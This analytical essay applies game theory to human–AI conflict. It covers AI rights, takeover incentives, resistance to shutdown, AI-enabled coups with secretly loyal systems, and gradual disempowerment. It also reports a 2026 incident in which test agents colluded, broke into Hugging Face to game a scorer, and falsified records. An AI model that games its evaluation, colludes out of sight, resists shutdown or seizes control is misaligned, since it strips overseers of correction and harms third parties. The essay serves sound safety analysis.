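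This solution is fragile. If the payoff from a one-sided attack were 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up at least 1,000 to satisfy the AI, which would leave them with less than 3,000, and no version of the right would work. People would also be tempted to take the right back, since every improvement for the AI makes them worse off.

Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. An AI might invent a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it likes. Without property rights, it could not keep the computing power, and if it could not sue over harm, people could force it to work by threatening to destroy it.

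People and AI systems could not rely on a contract not to attack each other. If one side broke it and won, the loser and the courts might no longer exist. Small contracts avoid this problem because a court can enforce each of them. They also give both sides something to lose in a war.

In the resulting game, each side gets 3 from every round of honest trade. An attack ends the game, and a lone attacker gets a total of 5,000 while the victim gets 0. After 1,667 rounds, each side has gained more than 5,000 from trade, so Salib and Goldstein conclude that peace becomes the better choice.

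### How valuable trade has to be

Repeating the original dilemma would not be enough to sustain peace. Suppose its payoffs are 3, 5, 1 and 0 in every round, an attack is final, and the winner keeps getting 5. The attacker then gets 5 in the round of the attack (d) and in every later round (w), but would get only 3 per round under peace (c), so peace fails at every discount factor.

Trade can change this by raising c, but in this example it has to add at least 2 to each side's payoff per round. A smaller gain may be enough if attacking lowers the attacker's payoff at first, but only for less patient players. With c = 4, d = 1 and w = 5, peace holds only if δ is at most 0.75.

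Salib and Goldstein get a more favourable result because the winner of their game receives 5,000 once and nothing afterwards. In the notation used here, c = 3, d = 5,000 and w = 0, so players are more likely to keep the peace if they are patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just mean more rounds of trade. But at δ = 0.99, even endless trade is worth only 300, and it is worth 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. If a round is a day, that threshold means valuing a payoff a year away at 80 per cent or more of the same payoff today. If a round is a year, it allows almost no discounting.

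The model's rules also discourage late attacks, because the payoff from attacking replaces everything a player earned before. In the appendix's three-round example, cooperation yields 4 a round and a one-sided attack yields 10 in total, so a player earns more by cooperating throughout, which yields 12. If players kept their earlier payoffs, one who attacked in the third round would add 10 to the 8 already earned and end up with 18. Each side would then attack in the last round and, expecting this of the other, would attack in earlier rounds too, as in a prisoner's dilemma with a known end.

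In another respect, the model understates the case for peace. The trading game leaves out the resources each side keeps if nobody attacks, which were worth 3,000 in the original table. If they are counted, an attack gains only 2,000 more than peace without trade.

The comparison then depends on what the winner can do with the extra 2,000. If resources yield a fixed return of 0.1 per cent in each round, a side gets 6 per round from peace (3 from its own resources and 3 from trade) and 5 after an attack. At 0.2 per cent, it gets 9 from peace and 10 after an attack. For any number of rounds, peace is better only if the return is below 0.15 per cent, because above that rate the captured resources yield more than the trade they replace.

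Even when trade is worth more than victory, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because neither side wants to hold back while the other attacks. Salib and Goldstein say that cooperation is still the safer choice by a standard test, which compares a player's choices on the assumption that the other is as likely to attack as not. With their payoffs, cooperation passes this test only if peace is worth more than 5,000 + 1,000 − 0 = 6,000. Chassang and Padro i Miquel derived the same condition for two equally strong groups that fear a surprise attack. Satisfying it takes 2,000 rounds of trade, rather than the 1,667 needed to make trade worth more than victory. In the three-round example, attacking and cooperating are equally good by this test.

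The evidence cited here that trade reduces violence comes from relations between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. These findings support the idea that trade gives people a stake in peace, but they are weaker evidence about an AI that could permanently remove its trading partner and might not need that partner.

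### What people could still sell

Trade can keep the peace only as long as people have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to eventually become better than people at every useful task, but think trade could continue because of comparative advantage. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

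Because an AI can copy itself, it may be short of computer chips rather than time. For example, an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers, even if its robots could do the work better, because controlling the robots would use chips that could be searching for primes. The more primes it can find with each chip, the more it gains by leaving other work to people.

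This fails if people also need the scarce resource. An AI that was short of energy would prefer to do the work itself and take the energy that keeps people alive. Salib and Goldstein concede this, and also that rights would not restrain an AI so powerful that it could win a conflict with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from trade.

Comparative advantage also isn't enough to support their argument. It shows that both sides can gain something from trade, but peace requires that the AI gain more from trade than from seizing what people own. A more capable AI might gain more from hiring people, but it could also make better use of their land and power stations. And if it could defeat people without killing them, it might keep their labour by forcing them to work.

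### When the AI's chance of winning grows

Salib and Goldstein stress that an AI likely to win a war may still prefer peace, because war is destructive and ends trade. Suppose that people and an AI split a total payoff of 6 equally, and that war permanently destroys a fifth of it, leaving 4.8 for the winner and nothing for the loser. A very patient AI would attack if its chance of winning was above 62.5 per cent. If trade raised each side's peacetime payoff from 3 to 4, the threshold would rise to 83 per cent.

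A stronger AI might also win with less damage. If war destroyed only a twentieth of the pie, the critical chance would fall to 70 per cent even with trade. People could offer the AI better terms. With trade the total is 8, and an AI with a 95 per cent chance of winning 4.8 would accept anything above 4.56. But people could expect only 0.24 from a war, so they might have to accept little more than that. As the AI grows stronger, a peaceful agreement may still be possible, but it can leave people with a very small share.

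The transition is more dangerous if people expect it. Suppose their chance of winning a fight is 0.8 today but will be only 0.1 from the next round on. In the example where fighting destroys a fifth of the pie, people can lock in 3.84 a round by fighting now, and the AI will be able to lock in 4.32 a round by fighting later. At δ = 0.9, peace under Powell's test requires a pie of at least 3.84 + 0.9 × 4.32 ≈ 7.73. A pie of 6 is too small, so people attack first, but the 8 available with trade is enough to prevent this.

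Salib and Goldstein claim that rights which benefit both sides avoid this motive for preventive war. The test supports this claim only if trade raises the total enough, which in the example means by at least 29 per cent at δ = 0.9 and by about 36 per cent if both sides are very patient. With a total of 8, peace fails again once δ is above about 0.96.

Rights could also speed up the change, because an AI that can earn money can spend it on weapons, influence or research to improve itself. Salib and Goldstein reply that conflict would occur anyway without rights, so in their model rights can at worst delay it. They acknowledge that the delay might be harmful, because people might have had some chance against the original AI but none against the one it became.

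They would therefore attach duties to the rights. AIs could not invest in weapons or political influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight, and they would have to disclose how they used their computing power. They would also have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves. Penalties would depend on how much closer a violation had brought the AI to being ungovernable, even if the violation had caused no harm yet. These duties would have to work before an AI became too strong for courts to reach, because fines could not deter it after that.

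People could also make victory worth less to an AI. Salib and Goldstein mention a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over, which might hurt the AI much more than it hurt people. If such a system destroyed a third of the 6 at stake, the winner would get 4, no more than the AI already gets from peace with trade. But the system would deter an attack only if the AI could not disable it first.

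### Disagreements about strength and bargains that change it

In the models so far, both sides know each other's chances of winning. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, doubts that they would. Test scores do not translate into odds of victory, and AI systems can behave unexpectedly outside the conditions in which people tested them. There has also been no earlier war between people and AIs to learn from. Many people may assume that an AI could never be more than an obedient tool and so see no reason to bargain with it. Each side might also bluff, and a bluff is harder to detect when abilities are hard to measure.

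Uncertainty about who would win does not cause war by itself, because both sides can be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. Disagreement about the odds rules out a bargain only if it is large enough. If war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, the AI's estimate of its own chance of winning must exceed the people's estimate of that chance by more than 25 percentage points. For example, people who are certain of winning value war at 0.8 of the total. If the AI puts its own chance at 30 per cent, it values war at 0.24, and no division can give both sides as much as they expect from fighting. If it put its chance at 20 per cent, some division would be acceptable to both. Fighting would reveal who was right, but a side whose first defeat is permanent would find out too late to bargain.

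Goldstein also expects power to shift quickly, because more data and computing power make AI systems more capable, some abilities may appear suddenly, and AIs may help build better AIs. As in Fearon's work, sudden shifts are the most dangerous.

People and AIs might bargain over some things that would themselves shift power. Accepting an off-switch would make an AI easier to defeat, and letting an AI improve itself would make people easier to defeat later. Goldstein compares this to bargaining over a strategic territory such as the Golan Heights. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift some power to the AI.

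A limited shift does not have to cause a war, however. In Powell's version with permanent losses, if the side that must give way makes the offers and war destroys a fifth of what is being divided, the AI's chance of winning would have to jump by more than 25 percentage points for war to break out. People could therefore let the AI improve in small steps and test it after each one. This would work only if they could measure its abilities and no single step brought a sudden leap, and Goldstein doubts both. An off-switch that works only some of the time would also take away less of the AI's power than a reliable one. Salib and Goldstein think that even an unreliable switch could help deter an attack.

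Goldstein thinks a war between people and AIs would be hard to keep limited. Countries at war often stop at a river or a border, or spare each other's cities, because each side can see the limit and has something similar to lose. AIs may have no cities, territory or civilians, and their data centres may be inside human cities. People would then have nothing equivalent to spare in return for their own protection. Salib and Goldstein assume that attacks aim at total victory, and the lack of such limits is another reason a conflict might go that far even if both sides would prefer a limited one.

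Goldstein suggests creating such limits by giving AIs a physical territory, perhaps in Antarctica, and keeping military AIs separate from civilian ones. Other proposals include better tests of AI abilities, limits on how fast those abilities grow, and a place for AIs in democratic institutions. Territory could make a war easier to contain, but it might also give AIs a base for resisting shutdown.

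### When seizing control pays

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when an AI would gain by taking control. The AI gets 1 in each round while it operates. As long as it cooperates, people shut it down with probability r after each round, and once shut down, it gets 0 forever. If it instead "confronts" people, it gives up the current round's payoff and loses a further one-off amount C. Confrontation always succeeds, and the AI then gets 1 in every later round with no risk of being shut down, so both shutdown and the AI's escape from control are absorbing states.

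Cooperating is worth a total of 1/(1 − δ(1 − r)), and confronting is worth δ/(1 − δ) − C. The AI should therefore confront people if

C < δ/(1 − δ) − 1/(1 − δ(1 − r)).

If confronting costs nothing beyond the lost round, this holds when δ is greater than 1/(1 + √r). With a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per round, that is about 0.91. With a chance of 1 in 10,000, it is about 0.99. The first four columns of this table use Saklakov's examples:

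| δ | Chance of shutdown per round | Total value of cooperating | Highest cost the AI would pay | Chance of success needed if C = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.3 | 48.7 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.3 | 3.7 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.3 | would not confront | would not confront |

In the last column, a takeover can fail, and the AI gets nothing if it does. A patient AI that faces a 1 per cent risk of shutdown would leave people alone if its chance of success were below 50 per cent. If the risk of shutdown were 5 per cent, a 17 per cent chance of success would be enough for it to attempt a takeover.

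In Saklakov's model, the AI either confronts people at once or never does, because waiting only exposes it to more risk. Saklakov notes that if the AI's chances of success improved over time, it might have a reason to wait, so cooperation today would not prove that it had no incentive to take over.

The model leaves out trade, which could make peace more valuable to the AI. At δ = 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown in each round, the AI would prefer peace only if its payoff per round were almost twice as high as under independence. At δ = 0.999, the payoff would have to be about eleven times as high, because the AI values later rounds more but the risk of shutdown still limits cooperation to 100 rounds on average. The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would therefore have to reduce the risk of shutdown as well as make the AI richer, since wealth alone would do little to restrain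 a very patient AI whose owner could still delete it.

### Aligned and misaligned agents

Saklakov defines an AI as misaligned if nothing in its goals counts against harming or disempowering people, so that C includes only practical losses, such as resources. An aligned AI would regard a takeover as so bad that C is larger than any possible gain. By definition, it would never confront people, however likely they were to shut it down. The definition specifies the incentive developers would have to create, but not how to create it or check that it is there.

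Saklakov also argues that almost every misaligned AI would want to prevent its own shutdown, based on a theorem by Turner and colleagues about agents with randomly chosen goals. The formula above supports a narrower conclusion, because a misaligned AI does not gain by confronting people if it is impatient or would lose too much in taking over.

Some AIs fall between the two types because they share some of people's goals. Suppose an AI cares about results in the world and expects its replacement to achieve half as much of what it wants. Shutdown is then worth 0.5 a round to it instead of 0. At δ = 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk, the largest loss it would accept in carrying out a takeover falls from 48.7 to 23.9. Partial alignment can therefore prevent a takeover if carrying one out involves a large enough loss.

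Saklakov then lets people respond, either by trusting the AI or by shutting it down first. Both sides know each other's incentives. If the AI would lose by confronting people, trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium. If it would gain, people expect an attack and act first, so Saklakov concludes that peace is impossible. Saklakov extends this conclusion to an AI that would neither gain nor lose. But such an AI has no reason to abandon cooperation, so peace is still an equilibrium by the usual definition.

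A more important problem is that the risk of shutdown stays the same even if people choose to trust the AI. If trust meant that they would never shut it down, r would be 0. Even a misaligned AI would then lose one round's payoff plus C by confronting people and gain nothing, so it would cooperate. Peace could therefore depend on what each side expects of the other. However, people might find it hard to keep a promise never to shut the AI down, because they would want to replace it once they had a better one. They would also give up their means of correcting the AI if they had misjudged its goals. The AI would have reason to doubt any promise that people could later break.

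### Two players or many

These models treat people, and usually AIs as well, as a single player. Salib and Goldstein defend this simplification as common in models of war between countries, which also contain many people with different interests. But it can hide differences in people's incentives. In their own account of shutdown, the company that shuts down an AI gets the benefit, while anyone who might come to the company's aid, perhaps all of humanity, shares the risk of retaliation. A company may therefore attack when people as a whole would do better to keep the peace. Giving AIs rights would also end the company's ownership of its AI, while many of the gains from trade would go to others.

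Salib and Goldstein answer that law coordinates people. Police, judges and companies mostly follow it, so a change in the law can change what people do collectively. This answer is reasonable within one country but less convincing between countries, since a government that grants rights to AIs cannot stop another from treating them as property. Saklakov adds that human groups might compete to control an AI or bid for its loyalty. One group's offer could then give the AI a reason to turn against the others.

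AIs might not act together either. Salib and Goldstein reply that millions of copies with the same goals would in effect be one decision-maker if they could coordinate. They also think the first such AI would plausibly discourage investment in others. Goldstein describes how AIs with different goals could learn to act together, such as by organising strikes, pooling money, voting online and protecting each other. These AIs could fight a guerrilla war inside existing countries even without anything like a government. Goldstein concludes that the structure of the game matters more than how the AIs are organised.

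But the number of separate players is part of that structure. Goldstein implicitly accepts this by suggesting that people build AIs that think in very different ways, so that the AIs find it harder to coordinate. In the coalition model with three players, suppose people have power 3 and two AIs have power 4 and 5. If the AIs have different goals, no two players can form a safe alliance, so all three survive. If the AIs share goals and do not fear each other, they have 9 of the 12 units of power and can eliminate people.

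Saklakov conjectures that a single AI with something to gain from a takeover could destabilise a world with many AIs. In the coalition example, such an AI with a power of 5 has to leave the other two alone. If its power grew to 8 while theirs stayed the same, it would hold more than half of the total and could eliminate both.

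## How closely AI entrenchment matches an absorbing state

In the formal models of conflict between people and AI systems, victory is permanent by assumption. In reality, an AI system or the people using it would have to entrench themselves, which means reaching and keeping a position from which nobody could remove or effectively punish them. Whether entrenchment works like an absorbing state depends on how the position could end, whether its holder lasts as long as the position does, and how much the holder cares about the distant future.

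### Sudden seizures

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, considers how a head of state, a military leader or the head of an AI company could take over a country. It assumes AI systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, planning and hacking. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to obey. The threat of refusal survives most coups and lowers the ruler's minmax payoff. If AI systems loyal only to the ruler did the work instead, strikes and disobedience would lose most of their force.

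AI systems could also be secretly loyal to someone. The head of an AI company might have each generation of systems build a hidden loyalty into the next, including the systems an army eventually uses to control its weapons. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to hack the army or build more weapons than it has. They might not need to control most of the army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening.

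In the coalition model, players often refuse to join an attack because a stronger accomplice would turn on them afterwards. The same fear should discourage people from helping with an AI-enabled coup, since Forethought expects that the new ruler could replace even close allies with AI. But a leader who already has enough loyal AI systems may not need human help.

Forethought thinks that coup leaders could stay in power indefinitely by having AI systems preserve and pursue their goals. That requires the systems to stay loyal, and Forethought warns that some might only appear loyal and later take power for themselves. Suppose a ruler seizes all of a pie of 6 but then has a 1 per cent chance per round of losing it to the AI. At δ = 0.99, the ruler averages about 3.0 a round, hardly more than an equal split would give. Everyone else stays shut out whether the ruler or the AI is in charge, so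 the seizure can still be permanent for them.

An AI system that held power itself would not age and could run in many places at once, but it would depend on people until machines could maintain its chips and power supply. An organisation run by AI, such as a company whose AI managers own property and hire staff, could outlast every model that works for it, just as ordinary companies outlast their directors. A court could still dissolve the company or freeze its accounts, unless the company had moved beyond the court's reach or become too important to close.

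### Slow dependence

People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work and participation. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, and changes in one area encourage changes in the others. The result could be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence.

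AI entrenchment can happen without anyone breaking an agreement, unlike the deviations in the models. Suppose that each of 1,000 firms can gain 1 a round by replacing its staff with AI, and that each replacement reduces every firm's payoff by 0.002 a round by weakening public control. A firm gains 0.998 a round from its own decision, but if all the firms do the same, each loses 1 a round. They would do better to hold back together, but no single firm does much harm, so it is unclear whom the others should punish.

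The early steps of entrenchment are usually reversible. A power company that replaces its control-room staff with AI can rehire them a year later, but after twenty years most will have retired and nobody will have trained successors. The chance of returning to the old arrangement falls as dependence grows, and a lower chance of return can make a deliberate seizure more tempting. In the earlier example of a closed state that can reopen, a seizure at δ = 0.99 yields a lower payoff than cooperation if the chance of reopening is 1 in 100 per round, but a higher one if it is 1 in 1,000.

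People may never find a good moment to resist, much like the side in Fearon's model that gives up land in small pieces without ever fighting.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and reasoning for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a hacking test. Each agent had to exploit a specified flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data, which was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face.

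The agents wanted to pass the test. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the hidden data, and they could have passed just by submitting it. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the data, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents.

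The agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task, but they seldom stopped because of it. People could still stop them. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, the company detected and ended the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running the day before Hugging Face cut off access, probably because something outside their control shut them down. OpenAI later deactivated the main model involved. The agents had obtained private records, a breach that nobody can fully undo, but they had not gained the ability to prevent a response.

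Stopping the agents once did not stop the behaviour permanently. Earlier agents had exchanged messages through OpenAI's internal software, and OpenAI erased those messages on 6 July when it replaced the affected system. By 8 July, agents in the new tests were communicating again. Agents also kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after Hugging Face had shut them out, although Wijk and colleagues did not investigate that activity.

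Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling the company a public nuisance. He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards. Alabama's attorney general had announced a subpoena in August, in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

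The threat of a lawsuit gives the developer a reason to prevent such attacks, but it cannot deter an agent that has no property and whose run will soon end. The developer therefore has to use training and controls to change what its agents do.

The incident is weak evidence about systems that are more capable or that pursue lasting power. These agents were trying to pass a test, so the fact that they did not take permanent control does not show that they would have failed if they had tried. The METR investigation did not cover whether they would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

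The investigation also shows how much oversight can depend on AI. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although about 5 per cent of the agents were copies of that model. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified records of what the agents had done. All the cases they found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer rather than people. A more capable system might hide its actions better, and the AI systems checking it might take its side.

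### Whether one player lasts

Unlike the players in most repeated games, an AI system may not last as long as the game. One run of a model can end within days, its developer may replace the model within months, and thousands of copies may be working on different tasks at once.

The agents in the break-in sometimes acted as if they belonged to one longer-lasting group. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another with the same task and more time left. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, and Wijk and colleagues did not notice any trying to free-ride. But the group coordinated unevenly. Agents overrode each other's work, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan. Some began signing their messages cryptographically after one agent mistakenly impersonated another.

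About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. One researcher said OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in some settings. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether systems from rival companies would help each other.

A model that expects its developer to replace it has less to lose by deviating. In the earlier example of a player who earns 3 a round with a 5 per cent risk of removal, trying to seize 6 a round permanently is worthwhile at δ = 0.99 if the chance of success is above 8.5 per cent. That player gets nothing after its removal, but a model may care about what its successors achieve. This makes cooperation more valuable to the model, but it can also make failure less costly. The table shows the chance of success above which an attempt is worthwhile:

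| Value to the model of its successors' work, per round | If a failed attempt doesn't affect the successors | If a failed attempt destroys that value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 1.5 | 6.0% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 51% |

If a failed attempt at entrenchment only brings forward the arrival of a successor that the model likes, the model risks very little and has reason to try even when it will almost certainly fail. Caring about its successors restrains the model only if people would respond to a failure by abandoning those successors or tightly restricting them. A developer that quietly replaced the offending model with a similar one would remove that restraint.

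The secret loyalties that Forethought describes are a related problem. If each generation of AI systems passes the same hidden goal to the next, the goal can outlast any single model. The relevant player would then be the whole line of models, which could wait much longer than any one of them.

### How language models weigh the future

Researchers have tested how language models respond when told the chance that a game will continue. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gave six models from 2024 and early 2025 one of Dal Bó's versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the one in which cooperation needs a δ of at least 0.54. The table shows how often people and models cooperated:

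| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in Dal Bó's experiment | 9.2% | 27.4% | 37.6% |
| Average of the six models | 33.3% | 38.4% | 37.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Claude 3.7 | 62.5% | 65.2% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.1% | 22.7% | 13.5% |
| o1 | 3.1% | 9.0% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The choice of model mattered much more than the discount factor. Wording mattered too. The models cooperated 33 per cent of the time when told there was zero chance of another round, but only 16 per cent of the time when told the game would last one round, although the two games are the same.

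In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) found a much stronger response to δ in one model. They ran tournaments with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0, for which cooperation needs a δ of at least 1/2. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85 per cent of the time at δ = 0.9, 77 per cent at 0.75 and only 2 per cent at 0.25, as the theory would suggest. GPT-4o mini cooperated 88, 87 and 96 per cent of the time at the same values. However, they ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents changed as more successful strategies replaced weaker ones.

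Results from 2026 are also mixed. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, most models cooperated more as δ rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.99 in a game where players give up some of their own payoff to help others. The effect was clearest in models trained to reason. *Interactive Benchmarks* tested values of δ from 0.70 to 0.95 in a repeated trust game, and most models earned the most at about 0.925. As δ rose further, earnings increased for some models and fell for others.

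Punishment does not always affect language models as it does people. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), agents who shared a common fund could pay to punish others in their group. This option usually raises contributions among people, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that could be compared.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested an irreversible move. In each round, agents chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The four models were GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model. Each version of the game had 80 runs of up to ten rounds:

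| Version | Games with an attack | Games with an attack in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 52 | 51 |
| Two agents who can send messages, unknown length | 34 | 33 |
| Three agents, unknown length | 65 | 59 |
| Two agents, known length of ten rounds | 80 | 60 |

Across all versions, 96 per cent of GPT-5 games and 33 per cent of Sonnet games ended in an attack. Sonnet never attacked in the two-agent games of unknown length, but all of its games with a known end had an attack.

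Agents who know which round is the last need not attack early in this game. Chupilkin gave the agents only a ranking of the outcomes. Suppose, in line with that ranking, that attacking a peaceful partner pays 3.5, mutual peace 3, mutual attack 1 and being attacked 0, and that payoffs add up over the rounds and stop after an attack. If two agents stay peaceful in the ninth round and attack each other in the tenth and last, each gets 3 and then 1. That total of 4 is more than the 3.5 from attacking in the ninth round, so they could stay peaceful until the tenth. The agents often reasoned backwards from the last round, as one can in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and concluded that they should attack from the start. That argument is incomplete here because an attack also ends the later rounds.

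None of these experiments varies the chance that the game continues and also includes an irreversible move, so they do not test whether greater patience makes language models more likely to seize a permanent advantage. They also tell the models how much later rounds count, so they do not show how much weight a model would give the future when pursuing its own goals. The Hugging Face agents offer a small hint, as they seem to have weighed what they would lose by stopping early. One with a large remaining budget hesitated to end its run for a risky experiment, and others looked for volunteers with little time left.

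### Would anyone be able to take power back?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, has warned for years that AI takeover is a substantial risk. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The Hugging Face agents are an example of the second problem, since hundreds of them attacked a company to find out how to trick a scorer. A takeover would also require a system that could gain control of much more than one company's servers and had a reason to keep it. Even if Christiano is right about the risk, the AI's control might not last forever.

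Other writers expect power to stay contestable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. They also warn that trying to confine advanced AI to a few developers would concentrate power. But slow adoption offers less protection against systems that cause harm before anyone adopts them. For example, a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

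Competition between AI systems could make a seizure of power harder. If five systems are equally strong, one has to become more than four times as strong to outweigh the other four combined. This protects people only if the others notice in time, act together, and don't share the same goals or hidden loyalty. Forethought considers a coup much more likely if only one project builds the most advanced AI, but thinks several projects would still leave a serious risk. One project could also pull far ahead once AI does most of the research.

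More players can also mean more potential attackers. Chupilkin's games with three agents ended in an attack more often than those with two. But no agent in those games could come to a victim's aid, and such aid is the main reason to expect competition to provide protection.

A successful takeover might still fail later. Suppose a regime replaces its AI systems every year, and each generation has a 99 per cent chance of passing on the regime's goals unchanged. Those goals would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 replacements. If each handover were 99.9 per cent reliable, the chance would be 90 per cent. The indefinite rule that Forethought describes therefore depends on very reliable copying. But AI systems that stopped serving the regime would not necessarily return power to the people who had lost it. Those people would still need leverage of their own, such as weapons, skills or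 control over supplies that the AI systems could not replace.
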